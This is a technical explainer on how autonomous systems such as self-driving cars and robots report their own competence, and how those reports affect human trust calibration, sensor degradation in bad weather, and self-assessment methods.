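# How autonomous systems that report their own competence affect trust in human-machine teams

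## What is a competence report, and when is trust in a machine well calibrated?

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots do much of their work without human direction, but usually with a person close by, such as a passenger, a pilot or an operator who can take the controls. A competence report is information the system gives that person about how well it is likely to do a task under present conditions. It may be a number, a label, a display, a sentence or a request for help. Roboticists work on producing these reports. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, investigate whether the reports lead people to trust and use the machine more sensibly.

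In January 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a programme aimed at producing such reports. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) said that a machine's competence rises and falls with changes in weather or lighting, and that autonomous systems at the time could not give their human partners any feedback about this as it happened. The programme's own page, DARPA's *CAML*, lists what learning systems were failing to communicate: their strategy for a task, how complete their training for it was, what factors might influence their actions, and how likely they were to succeed under specific conditions. DARPA hoped this information would let an operator decide when to leave a machine to its job, when to supervise it, and which of several machines to send.

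CAML has since ended, and DARPA's page gives no results. BAE Systems, one of the contractors, has published some figures for its own software, all from simulation. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes software that monitored a neural network as it judged distances to obstacles for a simulated car in rain, snow, dusk and darkness. The software scored above 95% at identifying the conditions that governed the network's competence, and in 90% of trials it correctly predicted which strategy the network would use. The paper reports no measure of human trust or team results.

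### Two cars at night in the rain

Jiangying Zhou, the DARPA manager who presented the programme, illustrated it with the example of a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports 90% accuracy in telling a person from an inanimate object, and more than 1,000 completed tries. The second reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 tries, and DARPA leaves the choice to the rider.

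The second car is the better choice despite its shorter record, because the first car's longer record mostly establishes that it gets about one object in ten wrong. Suppose the first car identified exactly 900 of 1,000 objects correctly and the second exactly 99 of 100. The Wilson interval is a standard formula that turns a tally of successes into a range of plausible underlying rates. At the 95% level, it runs from about 88.0% to 91.7% for the first car and from about 94.6% to 99.8% for the second, so the ranges do not overlap. The second car would still be ahead if its record were somewhat shorter. With fewer than 100 tries, a score that rounds to 99% means one miss in 67 to 99 tries, and even 66 right out of 67 gives a lower limit of 92.0%, which is above the first car's upper limit of 91.7%.

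The formula assumes that the tries are independent draws from the same conditions the rider is about to meet. But "at night in the rain" could mean drizzle under street lamps or a downpour on an unlit country road. If the second car collected its hundred tries on one bright avenue in one evening, its 99% applies only to that avenue. The two cars' records must also be comparable, since the first car may score worse because it drove harder roads.

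Accuracy and experience are therefore separate, and the rider cannot work out either from the other. Accuracy is the share of tries that came out right, while experience is how many tries there were and, more importantly, how many of the relevant kinds of situation they covered. Suppose that one encounter in 200 involves something awkward, such as a person crouching under a dark umbrella. Then 100 independent tries have a 61% chance of including no such case, compared with less than 1% for 1,000 tries. A very high score on a short record may mean only that the awkward cases have not come up yet.

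With its first delivery of CAML software, BAE Systems published sample reports that give the system's experience and its accuracy separately. One sample in *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020) states that the system has navigated obstacles in sunny, dry surroundings 1,000 times, with better than 99% accuracy in similar conditions. Another gives 100 tries in rain, with 80% accuracy, and recommends manual override. That recommendation depends on a standard as well as these numbers, because 80% is too low only relative to a level that a person has set.

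### Competence, and why people misjudge it

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competence, which it calls "competency", as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from a system if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. As a probability, competence is how likely a machine is to do a given task well enough under given conditions. A car can be competent at noon but not at midnight, even with the same software. Degraded conditions are circumstances in which a machine does worse than usual, such as fog, glare, snow or darkness.

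A self-assessment is a machine's own estimate of its competence. A robot can use this estimate internally, to slow down or pick another route. The estimate becomes a competence report when it reaches a human partner. A confidence score is narrower: it is a number that a system attaches to one output ("pedestrian, 0.93"), and it should give the probability that the output is correct.

People can judge one another's abilities without statistics because human skills come in familiar combinations. Somebody who watches a colleague reverse a van into a tight space can guess that she can also drive it down an empty street. Israelsen and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that our ways of generalising from a performance to a competence do not apply to AI systems, and they argue that autonomous systems often succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. A machine may do something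 very hard and then fail at something that looks trivial, so watching it teaches an observer less than he supposes. A partner therefore needs the machine to report its competence, but that report may be wrong. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to tell whether a given assessment is correct, and that a machine's perceived competence may or may not match its actual competence.

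### Misuse and disuse

The standard names for the resulting errors are older than CAML. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is its neglect or underuse. Misuse shows itself in failures of monitoring and in biased decisions. Disuse, they observed, commonly follows from alarms that go off falsely, because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without considering how rare the event is. An invented case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 95% of faults while also sounding in 5% of the fault-free hours. Only about one alarm in 54 is then genuine. An operator who learns to ignore the thing has learned something true about it, and will probably ignore the genuine alarm as well. (Parasuraman and Riley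 had a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the people who must work alongside it. Abuse can bring on both of the other errors.)

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research relies on, gives examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

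### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and Lee and See wanted to know what part trust plays in them. They found that some researchers defined trust as a belief, and others as an intention or a kind of behaviour. To resolve this, they used a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour: leaving a task to the machine or accepting its advice. A person who stops relying on the machine may resume control, which researchers on driving call a takeover.

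Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice.

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits the machine. One is calibration, the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. On a graph of trust against capability, good calibration is the diagonal line. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and points below it represent undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust".

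Resolution is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a machine's chance of success falls from 95% to 50%, but its operator's estimate of that chance falls from 80% to 75%. Her trust has moved in the right direction, but its resolution is low, because a large change in capability produced only a small change in trust.

Specificity describes how finely trust distinguishes between a machine's functions and between moments. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the lane-keeping and doubts the pedestrian detection, instead of holding one opinion of the whole car. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it follows the machine's competence from moment to moment, dropping as fog comes in and recovering when the fog lifts. A competence report can help most with temporal specificity, since a driver can learn from long experience,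 at best, how well a car usually performs.

The diagonal line assumes that trust and capability share a scale, but a score of five out of seven on a trust questionnaire doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. To judge whether someone overtrusts a system, a researcher has to ask what success rate the person expects or observe what the person does. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, lean toward behaviour. They describe calibrated trust as an exact match with a system's objective capabilities and actual performance, and say that the absence of both misuse and disuse reflects it. That absence is a reasonable sign of calibrated trust but hardly proves it, because reliance also depends on things other than trust. For example, a pilot who distrusts an excellent autopilot but uses it because the airline requires it commits neither misuse nor disuse, even though his trust is too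 low.

### Two things called calibration

Engineers also use the word "calibration" to describe a machine's reports. A report is calibrated if its stated probabilities match results, so about 80% of the cases that the machine marks 80% turn out right. An engineer can check this without involving a human partner. Trust calibration, by contrast, is the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual competence.

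A machine's report can be well calibrated when a person's trust in the machine is not, and vice versa. Suppose a delivery robot completes 80 out of 100 street crossings without help. If its screen shows 80%, the report is calibrated. But a supervisor who saw it stall twice on the first morning may still expect it to fail every time and walk it across each road herself, in which case her trust is badly calibrated. If the screen shows 99% instead, the report is badly calibrated. A supervisor who has watched the robot for months and ignores the screen may still expect about 80 successes, in which case her trust is well calibrated.

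Even a calibrated report may be of little use. If the robot shows 80% at every crossing, from quiet lanes to busy junctions, the figure is right on average but does not help the supervisor decide where to step in. The report lacks discrimination, the ability to separate the cases the machine will get right from those it will get wrong. Such a report is unlikely to produce trust with high temporal specificity, because it does not change when conditions do.

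### Why more trust is not the goal

Studies of competence reports measure three outcomes. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the machine, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how they act on that machine's abilities, and the useful measure is whether they leave the task to it when it will succeed and take over when it will fail. Team results are what the human and machine achieve together, such as parcels delivered, collisions avoided or correct diagnoses. The best team result is complementarity, in which the two together do better than either alone, but even well-calibrated trust does not guarantee it.

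An accurate competence report should sometimes lower trust. BAE's sample report for rain gives a figure of 80% and advises the driver to override. If the report is accurate and the driver had assumed the car was as good in rain as in sunshine, she should trust it less after reading the report. A study that measured success only by a trust questionnaire would count this report as a failure and would rate a display that read 99% in all weather more highly. Much writing on the subject nonetheless treats trust and team effectiveness as though they went together. DARPA's announcement, for instance, says that machines' inability to assess and communicate their competence "reduces trust and undermines team effectiveness".

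More reliance is not always better. According to research summarised in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people rely less on a diagnostic aid as its reliability falls, but below about 75% reliability they may keep relying on it even when they would do better without it. Increasing their trust in such an aid would make their performance worse.

People who readily trust automation can still be good at catching its failures, so high trust is not in itself a danger sign either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a scale of "complacency" to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%, the opposite of what we would expect if trusting people simply stopped watching. Lee and See tentatively suggest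 that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. They also warn that providing information about a machine will not by itself ensure appropriate trust, since the information has to suit how people actually come to trust things.

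## Why is a machine's average record not enough when weather and light change?

A machine's average record combines its performance in good and bad conditions, weighted by how often it operated in each. A self-driving car that has been right 95% of the time, mostly in sunshine, may be right far less often in fog, and a rider cannot tell from the average how much less. DARPA based its case for competence reports on such changes in conditions. How much these changes matter depends on how weather and light affect the sensors and how well the software handles the altered sensor data.

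### What weather and light do to sensors

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from a scene to a camera and scatter stray daylight into the camera, so distant objects fade towards a uniform grey. *FogDrive* (2026), which describes a synthetic driving dataset, grades fog by visibility distance, the range at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Visibility is about 165 metres in its light fog and about 50 metres in its dense fog.

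Rain and snow also blur the view, and they can cover the lens. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 driving sequences of K-Radar, a dataset recorded in many kinds of weather, by how much the camera could still capture. In nine of them snow, rain or fog hid the entire image, and in another 28 it hid part. Darkness leaves the camera with little light, so random sensor noise makes up more of the picture. Glare does the opposite: a low sun drives pixels to their maximum value and wipes out the detail there. (US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust.)

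Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but in fog each pulse passes through the droplets twice, on the way out and back. Fog multiplies the received power by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α measures how strongly the fog weakens light. In *FogDrive*'s dense fog, α is 0.06 per metre, so an object 25 metres away returns about 5% of the light it would in clear air, and one at 50 metres about 0.25%. Droplets near the sensor also reflect part of the pulse back. Where that reflection is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a point in empty air. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes the result as a veil of "ghost points" at close range that can obscure real objects. Airborne dust scatters the pulses in a similar way.

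Most lidars keep only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction, so a faint echo from a real object may never reach the software. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with a fog machine in a car park, with vehicles 10 to 20 metres from the sensor. In the sequences where fog cut the vehicles' echoes to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true echo was among the three strongest for only 34.9% of the rays aimed at an object, compared with 65.8% in moderate fog. They made the fog patchy because real fog is uneven, and a dense patch can hide a pedestrian while the rest of the view stays usable.

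Automotive radar uses waves a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog scatters them very little. But conventional processing leaves very few radar points per object, especially for pedestrians and cyclists (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, *RADE-Net*, 2026). A car with all three sensors therefore loses different abilities in different weather.

### Scenes unlike the training data

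Even when the sensors deliver a usable picture, the software may misread it. Engineers train a vision network by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The network learns whatever patterns work on those examples, and the patterns may not hold elsewhere. If every road in the examples was grey, the network may fail to recognise a snow-covered road, even in a sharp photograph. More training can fix that kind of failure, but it cannot make up for light that did not reach the sensor.

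A dataset of Swiss roads makes it possible to roughly separate the effects of unfamiliar conditions and lost light. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They also photographed the same places in clear daylight so that annotators could label things the bad conditions had hidden. One network they tested, HRNet, assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. Its score is the area where prediction and label agree, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over 19 classes. HRNet scored 80.4% on Cityscapes, the mostly clear-weather dataset it was trained on, and 35.3% on ACDC. After training on ACDC it scored 75.0%, recovering about 40 of the 45 lost points. Unfamiliarity seems to have lowered the score far more than lost light did, although the extra training also accustomed the network to Swiss roads and a different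 camera.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on ACDC. Their measure, mean average precision, combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The table shows their results for one detector, YOLO11m, beside those for HRNet.

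| Condition | YOLO11m, trained on clear days | HRNet, trained on Cityscapes | HRNet, trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 68.2% | 80.4% | – |
| Fog | 68.8% | 38.4% | 74.7% |
| Rain | 51.7% | 44.8% | 77.7% |
| Snow | 51.6% | 35.1% | 76.3% |
| Night | 31.7% | 20.6% | 65.3% |

Across the five detectors, the score fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The last figure probably understates the effect of fog, because the clear images came from a different dataset and held about 11 cars each, compared with about four in the foggy images. Scenes with fewer cars are likely to be easier.

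The night figure probably errs the other way. Mahin and colleagues gave cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight, but the night images contained 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score fell by 91% for those trucks, by 35% for people and by 22% for cars. If we count only cars and people, its night-time loss shrinks from 54% to about 27%, which is still a lot. Night also stays hard after training: *LiDSeg* (2026) reports on a network trained on all four ACDC conditions whose lowest scores, around 55%, came at night. (None of these figures describes a commercial car, whose makers can combine sensors and train on bad-weather data of their own.)

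A detector in use also needs a cut-off, the confidence score below which it discards a detection. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, chose a cut-off at which one detector missed no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, with the same cut-off, it missed 28% to 36%. Lower cut-offs brought the misses back to 20% but produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image.

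### The operational design domain

Engineers commonly deal with changing conditions by listing the conditions a system is built for, which they call its operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Its domain requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft within set limits of position and angle. A vehicle that can no longer meet such requirements must activate a fallback, which may mean moving to a lower-risk state, according to *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025).

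Such a list helps someone decide whether to send a machine out, but it is much less useful once the machine is under way, partly because the categories are coarse. "Fog" covers visibility of both 165 metres and 50 metres. According to *RAF*, the official weather labels in K-Radar do not capture how badly the weather degraded the camera image, so two drives labelled "snow" may have little in common. The machine also has to identify the current condition. Taylor and colleagues' method needed to know the weather, but their camera-only weather estimators could not isolate fog. Nor can a list include every condition a machine might meet. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) observes that many tests use the same weather categories as the training data, which leaves performance in unfamiliar weather largely unexplored.

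Machines also fail inside their domain and succeed outside it. Dario and colleagues tested the runway software on 2,212 synthetic images, and it made errors on 20.2% of them. A check against the domain caught fewer than a quarter of those errors. It also rejected 15.9% of all images even though the software had read them correctly. The check could cover only position and angle because the images carried no weather data. Artificial fog raised the error rate to as much as 29.3% without changing anything the check measured. A domain based on performance data would fit the machine better. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derives a readable list from the conditions in which a detector worked reliably, but still requires monitoring while the vehicle drives.

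### What a live report is worth

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and fog makes up 20% of cases. Its human partner is right 85% of the time in both. The machine's average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. If she knows only that average and her own accuracy, she should always rely on the machine. In fog, the team will then be right 60% of the time, although she would be right 85% of the time on her own. A screen that permanently showed 88% would not help her, because she needs to know which cases are in fog. In an icing experiment with pilots, researchers compared average with live information.

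| What the person does | Clear (80% of cases) | Fog (20% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on the machine | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always relies on it | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Takes over in fog, on a perfect report | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Same, but the report misses half the fog | 95% | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| Same, with false alarms in a fifth of clear cases | 93% | 72.5% | 88.9% |

A perfect report raises accuracy by five percentage points over constant reliance, and the flawed one in the last row raises it by less than one. Each fog case the report catches raises the chance of a right answer by 25 points and each false alarm lowers it by 10, but clear cases are four times as common as fog. If the report catches a share *h* of the fog cases and gives a false alarm in a share *f* of clear cases, the gain in percentage points is 5*h* − 8*f*. A report that catches half the fog cases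 therefore gives no gain once false alarms reach about 31% of clear cases.

Fog hampers people too, which the example ignores. If the human also dropped to 60% in fog, handing over would not improve the team's chances, so even a perfect report would add nothing. The machine's average also depends on how common fog is. In a month when half the cases are foggy, it falls to 77.5%, below the human's, although the machine has not changed. According to Ikeda and colleagues, robotaxi services are concentrated in warm, clear-weather cities, so their records may be a poor guide to how they would perform in a foggy one.

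A correct report that arrives too late to act on counts as a miss in the table, so a perfect fog detector that gives half its warnings too late brings the team back to 90.5%. A car at 90 km/h covers 25 metres a second. If fog limits the view to 50 metres, an obstacle comes into sight two seconds before the car reaches it. A driver who needs four seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer would need the warning at least 100 metres before the obstacle, so the system has to report on the road ahead.

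A robot's report of its competence can also become outdated during a task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated robot that chose one of three delivery points and drove there past craters and patches of dust that degraded its sensors. When the obstacles moved after the robot set off, a version that reassessed its chances whenever its observations departed sharply from its predictions completed significantly more deliveries than one that assessed them only at the start. The two versions did equally well when the obstacles stayed put. Each version made 100 attempts per setting. The robot acted on its own assessments, so the experiment shows the value of updating them but does not test how a human partner would use them.

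### Why people cannot simply watch for failures

Even a driver who can see fog for herself needs the machine's report, because her own view is an unreliable guide to its competence. Lidar works on a dark road where she can see almost nothing, and radar works in fog. Slush on a camera may blind it even when her view through the windscreen is clear. The worst errors are also the hardest to notice, because a false alarm may cause needless braking, whereas a miss, as Taylor and colleagues note, leaves no trace at run time. The driver learns that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian only when it does not slow down.

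People are also poor at watching automation that usually works. In the experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, when the automation's reliability was constant, even the group that did better missed nearly half of the failures. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not notice the navigation fault before the ship ran aground. One laboratory task and one accident cannot establish how often drivers would miss a failure, but there is reason to expect trouble as machines improve, because failures become rarer. If a car fails once in 500 hours and its owner drives for an hour a day, she will wait well over a year, on average, to see a failure. On nearly all of those days, she could have stopped paying attention without consequence. If the failures happen mostly in fog, months of watching the car in clear weather will not have prepared her for them.

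## How can a machine estimate its own competence?

People are poor at noticing when a machine is about to fail, so the machine has to estimate its own competence. The simplest estimates cover a single output, such as the label a neural network gives to one picture. A delivery or a drive involves thousands of outputs, and estimating whether the whole task will succeed requires different methods, most of which simulate the task in advance.

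### Confidence in one output

The last layer of a network that classifies images computes a raw score for each possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a network scores a picture 4 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "horse", softmax gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network picks "dog", and engineers commonly use the 93.6% as its confidence score.

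The percentage that softmax gives each label looks like a probability, but it may not match how often the network is right. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label on its example pictures, even after it gets all the labels right, which tends to push the percentages towards 100%. Softmax also divides 100% among the known labels, so a picture of a wheelbarrow must come out as some mixture of dog, cat and horse. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0. If the overall size of the scores held any clue that the picture resembled nothing in the training data, that clue is lost.

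In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) plotted softmax confidence for pictures from STL-10, a dataset of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The scores for right and wrong labels overlapped considerably, so softmax confidence was a poor way to tell them apart.

Temperature scaling is the repair that requires the least computation, because it fits only one number. It divides every raw score by this number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 lowers the dog's 93.6% to 73.6%. Engineers choose the temperature that makes the stated probabilities best match the results on a set of labelled pictures kept out of training. However, the same temperature then applies to every picture. The classifier that Warmsley and colleagues used got ships right 99% of the time and airplanes only 50%. If such a classifier gave 90% confidence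 to both, any temperature that lowered its confidence on airplanes to match its accuracy would also lower its confidence on ships.

Other methods produce a separate estimate for each picture. An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train independently for the same job, and disagreement among them marks a doubtful case. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout runs the picture through a single network many times, switching off a different random selection of its neurons each time, and measures how much the answers vary. This avoids the extra training, but 30 passes take roughly 30 times as much computing as one. Both methods can miss errors because they measure only disagreement. If none of the training pictures showed a road under snow, all five networks may mistake one for a field.

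A more direct approach is to train a second network to predict whether the first is right. ConfidNet, an early example, estimates the "true class probability", which is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, even if it chose another. If the classifier gives 60% to "dog" and 30% to "cat", and the animal is a cat, the softmax confidence is 60% but the true class probability is 30%. Nobody knows the correct label when the system is in use, so the second network learns during training to estimate the true class probability from the features the classifier extracts from the picture. In a successor, which Warmsley and colleagues adopted and tested with human partners, the second network instead learns to output 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. On the STL-10 pictures, its scores were mostly near 1 for right labels and near 0 for wrong ones, with much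 less overlap than softmax scores.

The second network takes little computation because it reuses what the classifier has already extracted from the picture, but this also means it cannot use any information the classifier missed. Its training also requires examples of the classifier's mistakes, which are scarce when the classifier gets nearly all its training pictures right. Warmsley and colleagues chose the method partly for its potential to handle unfamiliar data, but their comparison with softmax uses only STL-10 pictures, so it does not test this.

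### From one output to a whole task

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each output is not enough to predict whether a robot will finish its job. If a delivery needed 100 correct decisions in a row, each with a 99% chance of being right, it would succeed only 37% of the time. But some errors matter more than others. A car that misses a pedestrian in one video frame usually has another chance to detect them a fraction of a second later, whereas one wrong turn may lead a robot into a ditch. Estimating competence at a task therefore requires a model of how decisions and events lead to one another.

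Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework developed largely at the University of Colorado Boulder, starts from such a model. It applies mainly to machines that plan using a Markov decision process. This mathematical description of a task lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. A program called a solver then searches for the policy, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, that has the highest expected total reward. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate the framework with a truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network before a motorcycle gang catches it. Five factors make up the machine's estimate of its competence.

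| Factor | What it assesses | In the doughnut example | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation | Whether the machine's goals match what the user wants | Does the user mind a risky short cut? | Proposal |
| Model quality | Whether events match the machine's predictions | Does the gang move as the model predicts? | Working version, 2024 |
| Solver quality | How good the plan is, given the model | Did the solver look far enough ahead? | Working version by 2022 |
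| Expected outcome | Whether the plan is likely to give an acceptable result | Will the truck arrive in time, uncaught? | Working version by 2022 |
| Past experience | How the machine, or others like it, fared on similar tasks | Have other trucks met an ambush here? | Proposal |

In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) reported work only on solver quality and expected outcome, and assumed that the machine had understood its user and had a perfect model. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) added a measure of model quality in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*.

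The remaining two factors are harder to assess because they concern what the model leaves out. To assess how well it has interpreted a task, a machine would have to confirm that its model includes everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can do this. Past experience could fill some gaps. If fuel prices rose and the gang began ambushing trucks instead of chasing them, a truck whose model contained only chases would learn about the change from its own earlier deliveries or from another company's trucks. Nobody has yet found a way to turn this knowledge into a score.

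Solver quality is a factor because the best plan usually takes too long to compute. The truck's solver looks only a set number of moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues compare the rewards its plans earn with those from a "trusted" solver that has more computing time. Since the truck can't run the trusted solver on the road, they trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict the trusted solver's rewards on a new map. The resulting score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two solvers do equally well.

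On a map with 13 junctions, a solver that looked six moves ahead performed as well as a trusted one that looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 ahead. A truck that plans well in a village may therefore plan badly in a town, even if its sensors and map are faultless. But looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger map, a solver that looked just one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked between 4 and 19 ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers in this middle range detected enough of the danger to hesitate, and lost reward by loitering.

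### Scoring the expected outcome

To assess its expected outcome, a machine simulates the task many times using its own model and plan, and records how each run ends. Someone must also set the worst acceptable result, such as arrival in 60 seconds. Outcome assessment measures how far each run beats or misses this limit, because counting only the share of runs that met it would treat a delivery one second late the same as one an hour late.

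Let *z* be the result of a run, measured so that more is better, and let *z\** be the worst acceptable result. The upper partial moment (UPM) adds up the margins of the acceptable runs, each weighted by its probability, and the lower partial moment (LPM) does the same for the shortfalls:

UPM = Σ P(*z*) × (*z* − *z\**), over all results at or above *z\**

LPM = Σ P(*z*) × (*z\** − *z*), over all results below *z\**

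The ratio UPM/LPM is above 1 when the gains outweigh the shortfalls. Because the ratio has no upper limit, the last step uses a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to map it to a fixed range.

The published descriptions of this last step disagree. Israelsen and Ahmed mention a logistic transformation but give no formula. Conlon and colleagues give the score as 1/(1 + *e*^(−UPM/LPM)) and state that the ratio runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. But neither moment can be negative, so the ratio is never below zero and the formula never gives a score below 0.5. A robot that was certain to fail would therefore report middling confidence.

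The longer framework paper by Israelsen and colleagues has the missing piece, which is a logarithm. The logarithm of the ratio does run from minus infinity to plus infinity. Their algebra works only if the logarithm is natural, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the score then becomes very simple:

1/(1 + *e*^(−ln(UPM/LPM))) = 1/(1 + LPM/UPM) = UPM/(UPM + LPM)

The score is the acceptable runs' share of the total margin. (The framework paper rescales it to run from −1 to 1, so 0 is the break-even point.) The table shows the calculation for three sets of ten simulated runs with a 60-second deadline.

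| Ten simulated runs | On time | UPM | LPM | Score with logarithm | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 early by 10 s, 3 late by 20 s | 70% | 7 | 6 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 3 early by 10 s, 7 late by 20 s | 30% | 3 | 14 | 3/17 = 0.18 | 0.55 |
| All 10 late by 20 s | 0% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |

Conlon and colleagues translate scores into verbal labels, from "very bad confidence" below 0.25 to "very good confidence" from 0.75 upwards. Without the logarithm, the hopeless robot in the last row would announce "fair confidence". Their own robot reported "very bad confidence" when a box blocked its way, so its software presumably took the logarithm. (Their version also adds 1 to each margin in the upper moment, so that a run exactly on the deadline counts in the robot's favour. This would raise the first two scores to 0.56 and 0.19.)

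Operators could easily mistake the score for a probability of success. In the first row, the robot meets its deadline in 70% of runs but scores 0.54, because its late runs miss by more than its early runs gain. An operator who read that score as a probability would underrate the robot. Different situations can also produce the same score. Seven runs one second early and three runs two seconds late also give 0.54, although the worst delay is trivial. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately good score may reflect either likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss or the reverse, and most operators would want to know which applies.

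Where only success or failure matters, a machine can ignore the margins and compare the probabilities alone, which financial analysts call the Omega ratio. The score in the first row is then 0.70. This version can be calibrated in the ordinary sense, and engineers can test it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the result, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time, reporting 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.54 gives 0.24. A good Brier score shows that the robot forecasts its results well, though it may still perform badly.

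These estimates are more reliable when they are based on more simulations. Israelsen and colleagues used 1,000 or 10,000 simulations for their doughnut truck. Conlon and colleagues, whose simulator modelled a real robot in detail, used ten. If a robot's true chance of success is 70%, ten simulations will show five or fewer successes about 15% of the time.

A low score may also have a cause that the operator can't see. On an easy road map, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver before it had settled on a good policy, and the truck's outcome score fell to the minimum. The prediction was correct, since the truck would have failed with that plan. But a dispatcher might have concluded that the roads were impassable, when the solver only needed more time. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside the expected outcome.

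### When to reassess

An assessment made before departure can become outdated, as the simulated delivery robot's did. Repeating it every second would keep it current, but each assessment simulates the whole task, which takes a lot of computing. Conlon and colleagues' event-triggered algorithm uses a quick test to decide when to run the full simulation again.

The quick test is the surprise index, which is the total probability, according to the machine's model, of all observations less likely than the one just made. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be 5 metres along its path after ten seconds, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of half a metre. If the robot is at 5.1 metres, the index is 0.84, because the model gave an 84% chance of it being somewhere less likely. At 3.5 metres the index is 0.003, and something has probably held the robot up.

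Before the task begins, the robot simulates it repeatedly, stores the predicted state for each moment, and reports an outcome score. During the task, it compares each new observation with the stored prediction by computing the index for each quantity the designer has chosen to monitor, and keeps the lowest value. If this value falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present position, using what it has learned about its surroundings, then replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score.

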